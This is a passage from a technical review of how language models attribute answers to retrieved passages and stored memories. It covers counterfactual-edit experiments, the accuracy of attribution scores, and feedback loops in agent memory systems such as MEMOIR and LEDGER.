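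Wallat and colleagues suspected that models find the passages they cite by matching words. They tested this on Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained by its developer to cite retrieved documents. The model answered questions using five documents. The researchers then took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, added the phrase to a document that didn't support the claim, and asked again. In one case, they added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a page about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model said that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited that page, among other documents.

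When the altered document came from an unrelated question, the model cited it for the phrase in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents it had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These rates exclude new answers that no longer contained the phrase. Across all trials, the rates were 9%, 39% and 35%.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. They copied four words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage that it hadn't cited. The citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, the dataset Wallat and colleagues used, and for 2.9% to 14.8% on three other datasets.

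The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. Khan and Bhuyan had selected these passages because they were cited, so the model cited all of them without the planted words. With the four words planted, it cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its new answer, so this high rate isn't evidence that the planted words attracted citations. The rate is 11% to 20% when counting only citations attached to the relevant claim. Wallat and colleagues also looked at citations for the particular phrase, so this problem doesn't account for their 55%.

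Both experiments show that citations can follow matching words. They don't show where the answer came from, since the model may have taken it from the original passage both times and changed only the citation. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage contains the claim's words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to cite the passages. An overlap score and a citation may agree because both respond to shared words, so one only weakly confirms the other.

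### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined this decision inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A typical input had the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", a question about Uganda's capital, and the start of an answer. After "Kampala", they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening citation bracket to a full stop. They compared this with a run on an irrelevant sentence of the same form, and copied internal activations from one run into the other to find out which ones changed the preference.

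Copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore the citation or remove it. The question is identical in both runs, but the model processes that word differently if the document has already mentioned Uganda. The activations at "Kampala" were not among those with the largest effect, although one would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had supplied the answer.

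Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names and may run in parallel with producing the answer. This fits the planted-word results, but the design favours name matching. The irrelevant documents were about unrelated subjects, so a matching name always meant the document was relevant. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would be a harder test. The study covers only one model, given one document at a time. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces its answer, so the answer may still have come from the document.

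### Replacing a value and asking again

Wallat and colleagues proposed another test that they didn't run. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a model that relies on that document should either change its answer or arrive at the same answer in another way. They left the test for later because detecting the second outcome requires looking inside the model.

Abbas and colleagues instead treat an unchanged answer as the sign that the model used its memory. Their method is counterfactual substitution, which adapts a technique from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), where researchers replaced every occurrence of an answer in a passage with another name, date or number. It works as follows:

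1. Ask a question with the retrieved passages and find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip the case if the number is also in the question.
2. Replace the number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false number, label the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original number, label it as coming from memory. Discard the case if it gives neither.

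For example, they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. But when they changed the year of *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model still wrote 1977, citing three passages that no longer contained that year.

#### Why deletion gives different results

Editing a passage can affect a model's answer more than deleting it. Suppose that only two years are possible for the stadium, 1932 and 1951, and that the model's memory and the passages each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of 1932. Deleting the passages removes their contribution, while editing them to say 1951 reverses it, which changes the log-odds by twice as much.

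| Case | Log-odds from memory | Log-odds from passages | Probability of 1932 with passages | Without passages | Likelihood drop | Probability of 1932 after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

A model that writes the more probable year follows the edit only in case A. Yet the likelihood drop is largest in case C and nearly the same in A and B. When memory alone makes 1932 very likely, deleting the passages can lower its likelihood only slightly, so the drop is a poor measure of how strongly the edited passages would shift the model toward another year.

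Replacing a passage doesn't test this unless the replacement supports a rival answer. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) removes a passage to test whether it is necessary, and replaces it to test whether another passage can mislead the model. But the replacement is a whole passage that is on a related topic and doesn't support the answer. With Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA, removal and replacement changed the system's behaviour by nearly the same amount (0.61 to 0.63 on the paper's scale), as one would expect if both mainly took the evidence away.

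### How often the answer stayed the same

Abbas and colleagues tested six models on 800 questions each from ASQA, with five passages per question. The rates below are shares of the claims they could label. They discarded another 19% to 24% of cases.

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 17% |
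| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 94% |

The four larger models gave a citation for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, close to the rates for claims from the passages (93% to 98%). The citations for claims from memory were wrong as well as unfaithful, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. When the models followed the passages, they cited one that contained the number they gave in 86% to 99.5% of cases.

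The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, although the differences between the three largest are uncertain. The rise may be partly due to small models having memorized fewer facts. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) stated a false fact to 31 models and then asked about it. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53), but some of the smallest couldn't name a single book's author even without the false statement. The low rates of these small models therefore don't show that the text overrode a remembered answer.

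Model families also differ. Llama-3.1-8B kept the original number about twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B, a model of nearly the same size. Fouilhé and colleagues also found large differences between families, and further training after the initial stage made Qwen3 models rely on memory less but the instruction-tuned Ministral models rely on it more.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but also stated the true one and objected that the source looked wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it repeated the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. The other models almost never did this, so labeling each answer as coming from either the passages or memory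 may miss much of what more capable models do.

### Which scores predicted the result

The researchers then tested whether an attribution score could identify the claims the model made from memory, without any edits to the source. The table gives the mean AUROC across the six models for each of ten scores.

| What the score measures | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Change in entropy at the disputed number when the passages are removed | 0.79 |
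| Jensen-Shannon divergence at the disputed number, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| Change in the whole sentence's likelihood or perplexity (two scores) | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| Sufficiency: how well a passage alone supports the sentence | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out, using the largest drop or the sum of the drops | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| Necessity: the effect of removing a passage | 0.59 |
| Entailment checking | 0.51 |
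| TrustMargin, which weighs memory against the passages by likelihood | 0.46 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Adding the passages reduces the entropy a lot if the probability is widely spread without them, but hardly changes it if the model already gives "1932" nearly all the probability.

Only one of the dozen or so tokens in a sentence carries the disputed number, so scoring just that token avoids the dilution that affected the 50-token reply about Casa Verde. The gain over the sentence-level score was statistically significant on three of the six models. In practice, though, nobody would identify the disputed number in advance. When the researchers scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious score, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

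With 64 random deletions per claim, ContextCite scored 0.507 (95% interval 0.413 to 0.605) on Qwen2.5-7B, so fitting more deletions didn't improve on leave-one-out's 0.541. Abbas and colleagues explain that how much a passage contributes to an answer's likelihood is different from where the answer came from. They ran only ContextCite as published and rebuilt the quantities behind the other attribution systems.

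The test also reduces each method to one score per claim, to tell the model's memory apart from the passages as a group. Leave-one-out and ContextCite are mainly meant to rank passages, and the experiment doesn't test that because it edits all the passages at once. To find out which passage the model used, the experiment would have to put a different number in each one, as Sun and colleagues did with invented answers.

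#### Confidence with the passages present

With the passages present, confidence in the disputed number performed near chance on five of the six models, and entropy did no better.

Abbas and colleagues reason that a supporting passage makes the model confident whether or not it already knew the fact, so both kinds of claim get similar probabilities. In the table of invented cases, A and B have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.993 with the passages, although only A follows the edit. But without any passages, the models produced the number for 33% to 84% of the claims that came from memory, compared with 10% to 60% of the others.

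#### Entailment checking

Developers often verify citations with entailment checkers, which are models that judge whether one text follows from another. The four that Abbas and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of 0.532, where 0.5 is chance. They say the failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote.

That explanation doesn't fit the edited passages, though it makes sense for ordinary ones, where the source and the model's memory usually agree. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory gave a number that appeared in the cited passage, so the passages contradicted the claims and the checker should have given them low entailment scores. Instead, their average score (0.329) was higher than that of the claims from the passages (0.214). This looks like a weakness of the checkers, which are apparently not very sensitive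 to a single wrong number in a passage on the right subject.

#### What this implies for word overlap

None of the ten methods was an overlap score, so the experiment did not directly test Jaccard overlap or unigram recall, but its design suggests how they would perform. Abbas and colleagues selected only numbers that appeared in both the original answer and the original passages. Before the edit, the disputed number therefore matched in every claim, wherever the model got it, so it can't help an overlap score separate the two groups. The score would have to separate them using the surrounding words. An answer that copies a passage's phrasing may be somewhat more likely to have come from it, but a result near 0.5 would not be surprising.

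Searching for the number would be almost perfectly accurate on the edited passages and new answers, but this would prove nothing because the researchers assigned the labels by the same search. An ordinary overlap score could still be misleading. If the answer is "The stadium opened in 1932" and the edited passage says "The stadium opened in 1951", two of the passage's three content words appear in the answer, so the passage gets a unigram recall of 0.67 even though it contradicts the answer.

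### What an unchanged answer proves

The labels are reliable only if the edit removes the original number from everything the model reads. In an early version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues replaced numbers in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might then say 2029 in the text, and a model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title. People discovered the error when they checked 97 labels and disagreed with 18. Fifteen of those disagreements were due to the unedited titles. Correcting the error, and excluding cases where the number was in the question, lowered the measured rates from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

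The size of the edit matters too. The main results moved dates by 18 to 40 years, and the researchers tried smaller and larger changes on two models:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) had found the same pattern with edits that ranged from subtle to absurd. Models adopted the edited value less often when it was further from the truth or when they had been more confident of their answer without the document.

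One of their examples shows why an unchanged answer is ambiguous. When asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. With a document that gave the correct figure, 30 mg, it answered 30 mg. When they changed the document's figure to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. GPT-4o clearly relied on the document when the figure was believable, and the absurd edit made it stop. An edit can therefore cause a model to answer from memory, and the result is then weak evidence of where the original answer came from.

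Abbas and colleagues accept much of this. They say they measure resistance to contradicting evidence, and that the smallest edits come closest to showing where a claim came from. On that basis, 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B are better estimates than the figures from the main experiment. They have no such estimates for the other four models.

The rate also depends on the prompt, so a rate measured with one prompt is not a fixed property of the model. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original number in 5.4% of cases with no worked examples in the prompt and in 12.6% with four. Varying the number of passages from one to ten made no clear difference. Fouilhé and colleagues found that just rephrasing the question changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points.

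After correcting the leak, Abbas and colleagues asked three people to judge 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. The majority agreed with the automatic label in 82.8% of the cases that had one. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the researchers had credited the answer to the passages and the annotators credited it to memory, mostly because the model had objected to the false number while repeating it. These 18 disagreements are about how to classify a mixed answer, and they suggest that the rates may be too low.

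Small samples are a bigger problem for comparing the scores. Qwen2.5-7B had 35 claims from memory, but it had only four on ELI5 and three on QAMPARI. The method also covers only numbers. About 70% of ASQA answers contained a suitable number, compared with 16.5% on ELI5 and 21.8% on QAMPARI. Results might differ for names, reasons and instructions, and for models with more than 14 billion parameters.

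### What the model knew and what it used

The best scores compare the model's predictions with and without the passages, but they mostly detect whether the model already knew the fact. When the passages gave a different number from the one Qwen2.5-7B remembered, the model answered from memory for 29 of the 220 claims (13.2%) whose number it could produce without passages, compared with six of the 205 (2.9%) whose number it couldn't. A score can therefore do fairly well at detecting answers from memory just by separating familiar facts from unfamiliar ones.

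Among the 220 familiar facts, the AUROC of the entropy score fell from 0.776 to 0.651. It was 0.812 among the unfamiliar ones, though that figure is based on six positive cases. People most need the score for the familiar facts, because the model could have answered from memory or from the passages, and it usually followed the passages. Cases A and B in the invented table have this form, with memory equally strong in both, and the results differ only because the passages have more influence in A.

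Tests that teach a model new facts, such as WMDP-Cyber++, have the same problem, because fine-tuning changes what the model knows without showing when it uses that knowledge. Asking the model which source it used doesn't clearly settle the question either. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found in *Context or Knowledge* that a model's report of its source depends on internal state left over from answering, but they couldn't tell whether that state records which evidence the model used or only which evidence was available.

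Abbas and colleagues also tested whether the score was good enough to warn readers about claims from memory. Let $c$ be the cost of missing such a claim, relative to the cost of wrongly flagging a sound one. Flagging is worthwhile only if

$$\text{precision} > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

where precision is the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. If the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be right. The best precision on any of the six models was 0.45, so flagging did more harm than good.

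An AUROC of nearly 0.8 isn't enough because claims from memory are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory. A score with that AUROC would typically flag half of them, along with 14% of the rest. That makes 40 correct flags and about 129 incorrect ones, for a precision of 24%.

Treating a false alarm as being as bad as a missed claim is a harsh assumption, since a false alarm only sends a reader to check a good citation, while a missed claim leaves a misleading one in place. If a miss is five times as bad, the required precision falls to 17%. Flagging 35% of Qwen2.5-14B's claims would then reduce the total harm from both kinds of error by 46%, the largest reduction the researchers found. When a miss was counted as three times as bad, the reduction was 32% for that model, 7% or less for two others and zero for the remaining three. For a single important claim, making a small, believable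 edit to the passages and running the model again would be more informative. This takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as the score, but it directly tests whether the answer follows the passages.

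## Agent memory systems that learn from attribution scores

Editing a passage and rerunning the model is practical for a single important claim. An agent with long-term memory may retrieve several notes for every request, so some memory systems use an attribution score that takes much less computation. They then use the score to choose what the agent retrieves next time, so a mistake in it can change later answers as well as the explanation of the current one.

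These systems work in a loop:

1. Retrieve the stored memories that rank highest for the request.
2. Put them in the model's input and generate an answer.
3. Score how much each memory contributed to the answer.
4. Raise the future rank of the memories with high scores.

*Class RetrievalFeedbackSignal*, a page of FramersAI's developer documentation, describes a simple version of such a memory system. After each response, the software labels each retrieved memory as used or ignored, then strengthens or weakens it accordingly. Anand and colleagues published formulas and test results for their system, MEMOIR, which make it easier to see what this kind of feedback loop learns.

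### How MEMOIR updates a memory

MEMOIR gives each memory an importance between 0 and 1. When a request $q$ arrives, it ranks each memory $m$ by

$$S(q,m) = S_{\cos}\,(1 + 0.1\,w_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{imp}}) + 0.3\,S_{\text{BM25}} - \lambda D + b$$

Here $S_{\cos}$ is the embedding similarity between the memory and the request (rescaled to between 0 and 1), $w_{\text{rel}}$ is a relevance score, and $w_{\text{imp}}$ is the importance. The term $S_{\text{BM25}}$ measures word matches with the request, $D$ penalises memories that repeat each other, and $b$ is an exploration bonus. Only the importance depends on earlier answers, and at its maximum of 1 it nearly doubles the similarity term.

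After the model answers, MEMOIR computes the unigram recall $U_i$ of each retrieved memory and updates its importance:

$$w_{\text{imp}} \leftarrow \min\big(1,\; w_{\text{imp}} + 0.30\,U_i\,d_i\big), \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i + 1}$$

The discount $d_i$ gives lower-ranked memories less credit for the same overlap. In the Dana example, the booking note had a recall of 0.60 and the shellfish note had 0.25, although the shellfish note decided the answer. Suppose the booking note had rank 0 and the shellfish note had rank 1. The booking note then gains 0.18 in importance and the shellfish note gains 0.0375. After six similar requests, the booking note has the maximum importance and the shellfish note about 0.23. The discount makes this gap wider than the difference in recall alone would.

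MEMOIR's confidence gate has a threshold of 0.80 for the answer's average token probability. The answer about Casa Verde scores about 0.985, so the gate wouldn't stop these updates.

The exploration bonus favours memories that the agent has seldom retrieved:

$$b = 0.05\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+t)}{1+n_i}}$$

where $t$ is the number of requests so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved memory $i$. After 100 requests, a memory that the agent has never retrieved gets a bonus of 0.107, and one that it has retrieved 20 times gets 0.023. Importance can have a much larger effect. For a memory with a similarity of 0.60, full importance adds 0.60 to the ranking score. The bonus can therefore lift a neglected memory above a close competitor, but not above an equally similar memory that has built up a lot of credit.

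Anand and colleagues never let a memory's importance fall, because a memory can go unused for many sessions and then become essential. They also tried three rules that weakened, delayed or limited credit, and each reduced the retrieval of evidence for multi-step questions by 4.6 to 5.9 percentage points. An optional part of the system retires facts that a newer memory contradicts, but a memory that no newer one contradicts keeps any credit it received by mistake.

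### What a correlation of 0.447 measures

Anand and colleagues tested the scores on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations with questions about them. They compared unigram recall with a leave-one-out score on 1,905 questions, each labeled with the memories that contain the evidence.

| Score | Correlation with retrieving the evidence | Median time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unigram recall | 0.447 | 6.7 ms |
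| Leave-one-out | 0.493 | 67.0 ms |

Unigram recall looks like a strong choice on these figures, because it achieves 91% of leave-one-out's correlation in a tenth of the time and needs no extra model calls. The time saved is small compared with the roughly 1.2 seconds the whole system took to answer a question in a separate test, but leave-one-out's extra calls also cost money, and it needs more of them when the agent retrieves more memories. Leave-one-out is imperfect too, since it misses memories that duplicate each other. If unigram recall's mistakes were random, they would tend to average out over many requests.

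However, the correlation doesn't test whether either score credits the right memory. For each question, Anand and colleagues averaged the scores of all the retrieved memories, then correlated that average with whether the agent had retrieved the evidence. If the five retrieved memories score 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.2 whichever memory gets the 0.6. Shuffling the scores among the memories retrieved for each question would therefore leave the correlation at exactly 0.447, but it would change what the loop learns.

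A correlation of this size could also arise even if the model doesn't rely on any particular memory. When the agent fails to retrieve the evidence, the model may write "I don't know", which shares few words with any of the retrieved memories. When the agent does retrieve the evidence, the answer probably contains names from the conversation, which several retrieved memories may also mention.

Anand and colleagues report one figure for individual memories, a correlation of about 0.39 between a memory's importance and its usefulness as evidence, measured before the system merged any memories. But importance builds up each time the agent retrieves a memory, so memories about popular subjects would get high values even if every update added the same amount. The usefulness labels also mark support, so this correlation doesn't measure reliance either.

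### Small gains in retrieval

The practical test is whether the loop helps the agent find evidence. Without any feedback, the agent's top five memories included 58.82% of the labelled evidence. The table shows the change from that baseline:

| Version | Change in evidence found | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit without exploration | +0.42 points | −0.12 to 0.96 |
| Credit and exploration | +1.13 points | 0.21 to 2.05 |
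| Credit, exploration and the confidence gate | +1.50 points | 0.41 to 2.59 |
| Credit from reference answers, with exploration | +1.84 points | 0.52 to 3.16 |

Credit alone made no statistically significant difference. The full version had a real but small gain of 1.50 points overall and a larger gain of 7.17 points on multi-step questions. Most of the system's 11.92-point advantage over plain embedding similarity therefore comes from other parts of the ranking formula.

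Anand and colleagues didn't test exploration without credit, so some of the 1.50-point gain may come just from showing the model a wider range of memories. Assigning the same credit at random among the retrieved memories would also help show whether the overlap score contributes anything. The gains are in finding labelled evidence, and the experiment doesn't separately measure how much the feedback improved the answers.

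### How a wrong score reinforces itself

Suppose the agent's only record of Dana's allergy is the note "She is allergic to prawns and crab". The note shares no words with "Book Casa Verde for Dana on Friday", so it gets no credit even when the answer depends on it. The booking notes get credit every time. As their importance rises, they can push the allergy note out of the top five.

Nothing in the model's input then counts against Ocean Grill, so the model may recommend it with high confidence. That answer would pass the confidence gate, and the booking notes would get credit for this mistake too, because the answer contains "book", "Dana" and "Friday".

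The exploration bonus may eventually bring the allergy note back, and the model may choose Casa Verde again. But the note still shares no words with the answer, so its importance stays the same and its bonus shrinks. Anand and colleagues describe this sequence as a safeguard against irrelevant memories, but it also works against useful memories whose wording differs from the answer's. Exploration gives a neglected memory another chance to earn credit, but that credit still depends on the same faulty score.

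Anand and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap gives too little credit to paraphrases, numbers and short pieces of evidence, and that confident mistakes can reinforce irrelevant memories. They also warn that the loop could make harmful or private memories more prominent if they keep appearing in successful answers.

Credit also affects what MEMOIR merges. It combines similar memories only if an AI judge finds that the merged text preserves their content, and it requires a unanimous verdict if any of them has an importance of at least 0.30. The merged memory inherits the highest importance in the group, including any mistaken credit. An independent audit by another model found that none of 100 such merges lost information, compared with 18 of 100 without the judge. Deleting memories was much riskier, as two pruning rules lost needed information in 64% and 84% of the deletions that the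 auditor checked.

Retrieval can concentrate on a few memories even without an attribution score. *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) simulated random movement through networks of memories. In one network, adding retrieval that favoured frequently accessed memories raised the access count of the most-accessed memory from 5 times the median to 38 times.

But feedback doesn't always amplify errors in the scores. *When to Forget* (2026) simulated 10,000 episodes in which an agent preferred memories with better records of success. The resulting scores were about as accurate as when the agent chose memories uniformly at random (correlations of 0.895 to 0.899, against 0.890). A memory that got too much credit was retrieved more often and contributed to more failures, so its score fell. MEMOIR lacks this correction because its importance values can't fall. The simulation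 also made correction easier, since it had a reliable record of success and each memory's usefulness stayed constant.

Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, describe a memory system whose scores can fall. It starts with a forecast $u_0$ of a memory's usefulness and combines it with later observations:

$$u = \frac{k\,u_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i}{k+n}$$

Each observation $o_i$ is 1 for a good sign, such as a user's confirmation, and 0 for a bad one, such as a correction. The constant $k$ sets the weight of the forecast. With a forecast of 0.5 and $k = 2$, one correction lowers the score to 0.33. Leto detects these signs with rules about words, so the evidence can still be wrong. Leto also withholds memories whose scores are below a threshold, which gives those scores little chance to recover. Chen and Paracha call the score a heuristic for choosing memories, not an estimate of how much they help.

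Harmful memories can even have the highest overlap scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) varied how much of a memory's content also appeared in the current question. Memory reduced accuracy most when this overlap was intermediate and the old case resembled the new one but differed in a decisive detail. If the model copies the old conclusion, the memory that misled it will receive a high overlap score.

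### Retrieved memories that agents don't use

Answers to questions are short, so an overlap score at least has a clear piece of text to compare. But a coding agent may take dozens of actions after it receives a memory. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) studied 8,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The agents used three memory systems in four configurations.

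The researchers' method, MemUse, has an AI judge read the log of each run. For each memory, the judge sees the exact text the agent received, the rest of the agent's input at that point and its later actions. The judge rates whether the memory was relevant, accurate and new to the agent, whether it influenced any actions, and whether those actions helped. Software checks that the judge has read the parts of the log it cites, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a verdict.

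Most of the memories were irrelevant. Among the relevant ones, 51% to 80% went unused, depending on the system. In two of the three systems, most deliveries repeated information that was still elsewhere in the agent's input.

This repetition is one reason an action that matches a memory doesn't show that the agent used it. Suppose a memory says that a bug is in the date parser, and the agent then edits the date parser. The agent may have read the same file name in an error message two steps earlier, or it may already have planned the edit. An overlap score would credit the memory in either case. MemUse therefore compares each memory with what the agent could already see and checks the agent's earlier plans.

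These differences do not show up in success rates. All four configurations had success rates within 0.4 percentage points of that of agents with no memory, which is less than the variation among the runs without memory. Of the runs in which a memory helped, 23.2% failed, and 5 of the 16 runs in which a memory hurt succeeded. A system that credited every retrieved memory after a success would therefore reward some harmful ones.

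However, the verdicts don't establish whether the agent relied on a memory. Xu and colleagues describe them as observations of what happened, not estimates of what would have happened without the memory. A memory might have changed the agent's choice between two plausible files without leaving a trace in the log, and the judge would probably mark it as unused. In this study, the judge could also see the correct solution, which most users wouldn't have. Checking a verdict would require rerunning the agent many times without the memory, because the agent's runs vary so much.

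Popoto's *Observation Protocol*, another page of developer documentation, recognises part of this problem. It has separate labels for memories that appear in the response and memories that only informed the agent's reasoning, and it tells developers to dismiss coincidental overlap. But the developer's software has to supply the label, so it still needs a way to tell these cases apart.

An agent can also ignore a relevant memory that is in its input. Chen and Paracha tested whether agents followed preferences that users had stated earlier. With Leto, a word-matching check found the preference in 84% of inputs, and the agent followed it in 64% of those. An agent that received the entire conversation always had the preference in its input but followed it only 3.3% of the time.

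### Why outcome logs can't correct the scores

An agent that always retrieves the same number of memories cannot correct its mistakes using a log of which memories it retrieved and whether each answer was right. Behnam proves this for logs of any length in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*.

Behnam's example has four memories that the agent retrieves in pairs, using each of the six possible pairs once. That gives six results for four unknown values, which seems like enough. For simplicity, suppose each memory adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. Here are three explanations of the same invented log:

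| Explanation | Chance with no memories | Value of memory 1 | Value of each other memory | Chance with memory 1 and another | Chance with any other pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Others are useful | 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Others are useless | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Others are harmful | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

All three predict the same results for every pair, because we can add any amount to every memory's value and subtract twice that amount from the chance with no memories without changing the predictions. Retrieving more pairs won't help us choose among the three, but retrieving a single memory once and three memories together once would settle all four values, apart from random variation.

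The log in this example does show that memory 1 is worth 0.2 more than the others. It could be used to rank the memories, but not to decide whether to delete memories 2, 3 and 4. When memories interact, even the ranking can become uncertain. An agent that always retrieves five memories never retrieves one without four others, so the log can't separate a memory's own effect from the effect of combining it with others. Behnam's theorem covers interactions of any size.

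Two other common practices have a similar effect. If the agent always retrieves two memories together, the log is enough to determine at most their combined value. If each question has its own set of memories and the agent answers it only once, the log is enough to determine the value of at most one memory in the set. Behnam checked 14 memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none was enough to determine the value of any individual memory, although standard estimation software would still return a number for each memory.

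The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out reruns, because each rerun adds a result with one memory removed. The document scheduler in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, for example, used leave-one-out for its feedback. But the theorem concerns success, so the agent would also have to know whether each new answer was correct.

### Varying what the agent retrieves

Behnam's remedy, LEDGER, has the agent retrieve three, five or eight memories at a time and fills about 40% of the places with the least-retrieved of the 20 memories most similar to the request. It then estimates the values that can be determined from the log, gives each a confidence interval, and reports the others as undetermined.

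The least-retrieved memories were essential. On a shared store of 2,971 memories from HotpotQA, LEDGER determined 79.7% of the values. Varying only the number of memories retrieved determined just 0.1%, because the top three memories for a question are always among its top five.

The cost depended on how good the original retrieval was:

| Benchmark | Share of evidence found by ordinary retrieval | Change in accuracy with LEDGER |
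| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 93% | −2.6 points |
| LongMemEval | 46% | +0.8 points, not significant |
| LoCoMo | 24% | +2.7 points |

Replacing some of the top memories with others can help when ordinary retrieval does badly, but it tends to remove the evidence when ordinary retrieval has already found it. LEDGER also needs one store for all questions, and on LongMemEval, moving to a shared store lowered the score by 15.7 points before LEDGER made any changes.

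The figure of 79.7% is an optimistic estimate for practical use. The experiment ran each of 300 questions 24 times, and real users rarely repeat themselves that much. It also assumed that the memories' effects add up. The 2,971 memories form about 4.4 million pairs that might interact, far too many to measure separately from the 7,200 retrievals in the log. Even a value that can be determined in principle can still have a wide confidence interval.

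#### Random exposure

A memory that the agent never retrieves causes a different problem. Deleting it changes no answers, so any estimate based on past answers will be near zero, even if the memory would have been very useful. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express this by splitting a memory's value for a request into two factors:

$$U(m \mid q) = P(\text{retrieved} \mid q) \times U_R(m \mid q)$$

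$U_R$ is how much the memory would help if the model saw it. If the probability of retrieval is zero, the product is zero whatever $U_R$ is. In the tests, the agent never retrieved 54% of the memories that questions required on LongMemEval and 67% of those required on LoCoMo.

Their solution is to reserve some places in the model's input for random memories. Each memory in a chosen pool appears a fixed number of times, at randomly chosen points. Its estimated value is the average result when it appears minus the average result when it doesn't. The comparison is fair because the memory's appearances are timed at random.

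On LongMemEval, these estimates distinguished required memories from others with an AUROC of 0.664. Randomly changing which memories were in the store, while using ordinary retrieval, gave an AUROC of 0.542. The improvement came almost entirely from memories that ordinary retrieval never found. In a simulated clean-up based on the estimates, the agent deleted 5.2 required memories for every 100 places it freed, compared with 10.9.

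MEMOIR's exploration bonus makes rarely retrieved memories more likely to appear, but they appear for requests they already match fairly well, so the requests without them aren't a fair comparison.

Random exposure takes many requests. If two places in each request are filled at random from a pool of 32 memories, each memory appears five or six times in 90 requests. At the same rate, covering an average LongMemEval store of 487 memories would take about 1,370 requests. Behnam and Wang therefore used small pools, built to include the memories their test questions needed. A deployed system couldn't identify those memories in advance, and the pools chosen by the three practical rules they tried contained almost none of them.

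Their results also cast doubt on giving each memory a single score. Estimates specific to one question reached an AUROC of 0.784 on LoCoMo, but averaging over questions reduced this to 0.581, because most required memories mattered for only about one question in thirty. No way of combining past estimates had a correlation above 0.10 with a memory's contribution to new questions. Behnam and Wang conclude that their method measures a memory's value for a given question but can't be used to decide which memories to keep. Some simple heuristics were much less likely than either set of estimates to select required memories for deletion.

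This is a serious problem for any loop like MEMOIR's, even if its attribution scores are perfectly accurate. The shellfish note is essential for choosing a restaurant and useless for finding Dana's phone number, but it has the same importance value for both tasks.

### Influence that passes through earlier turns

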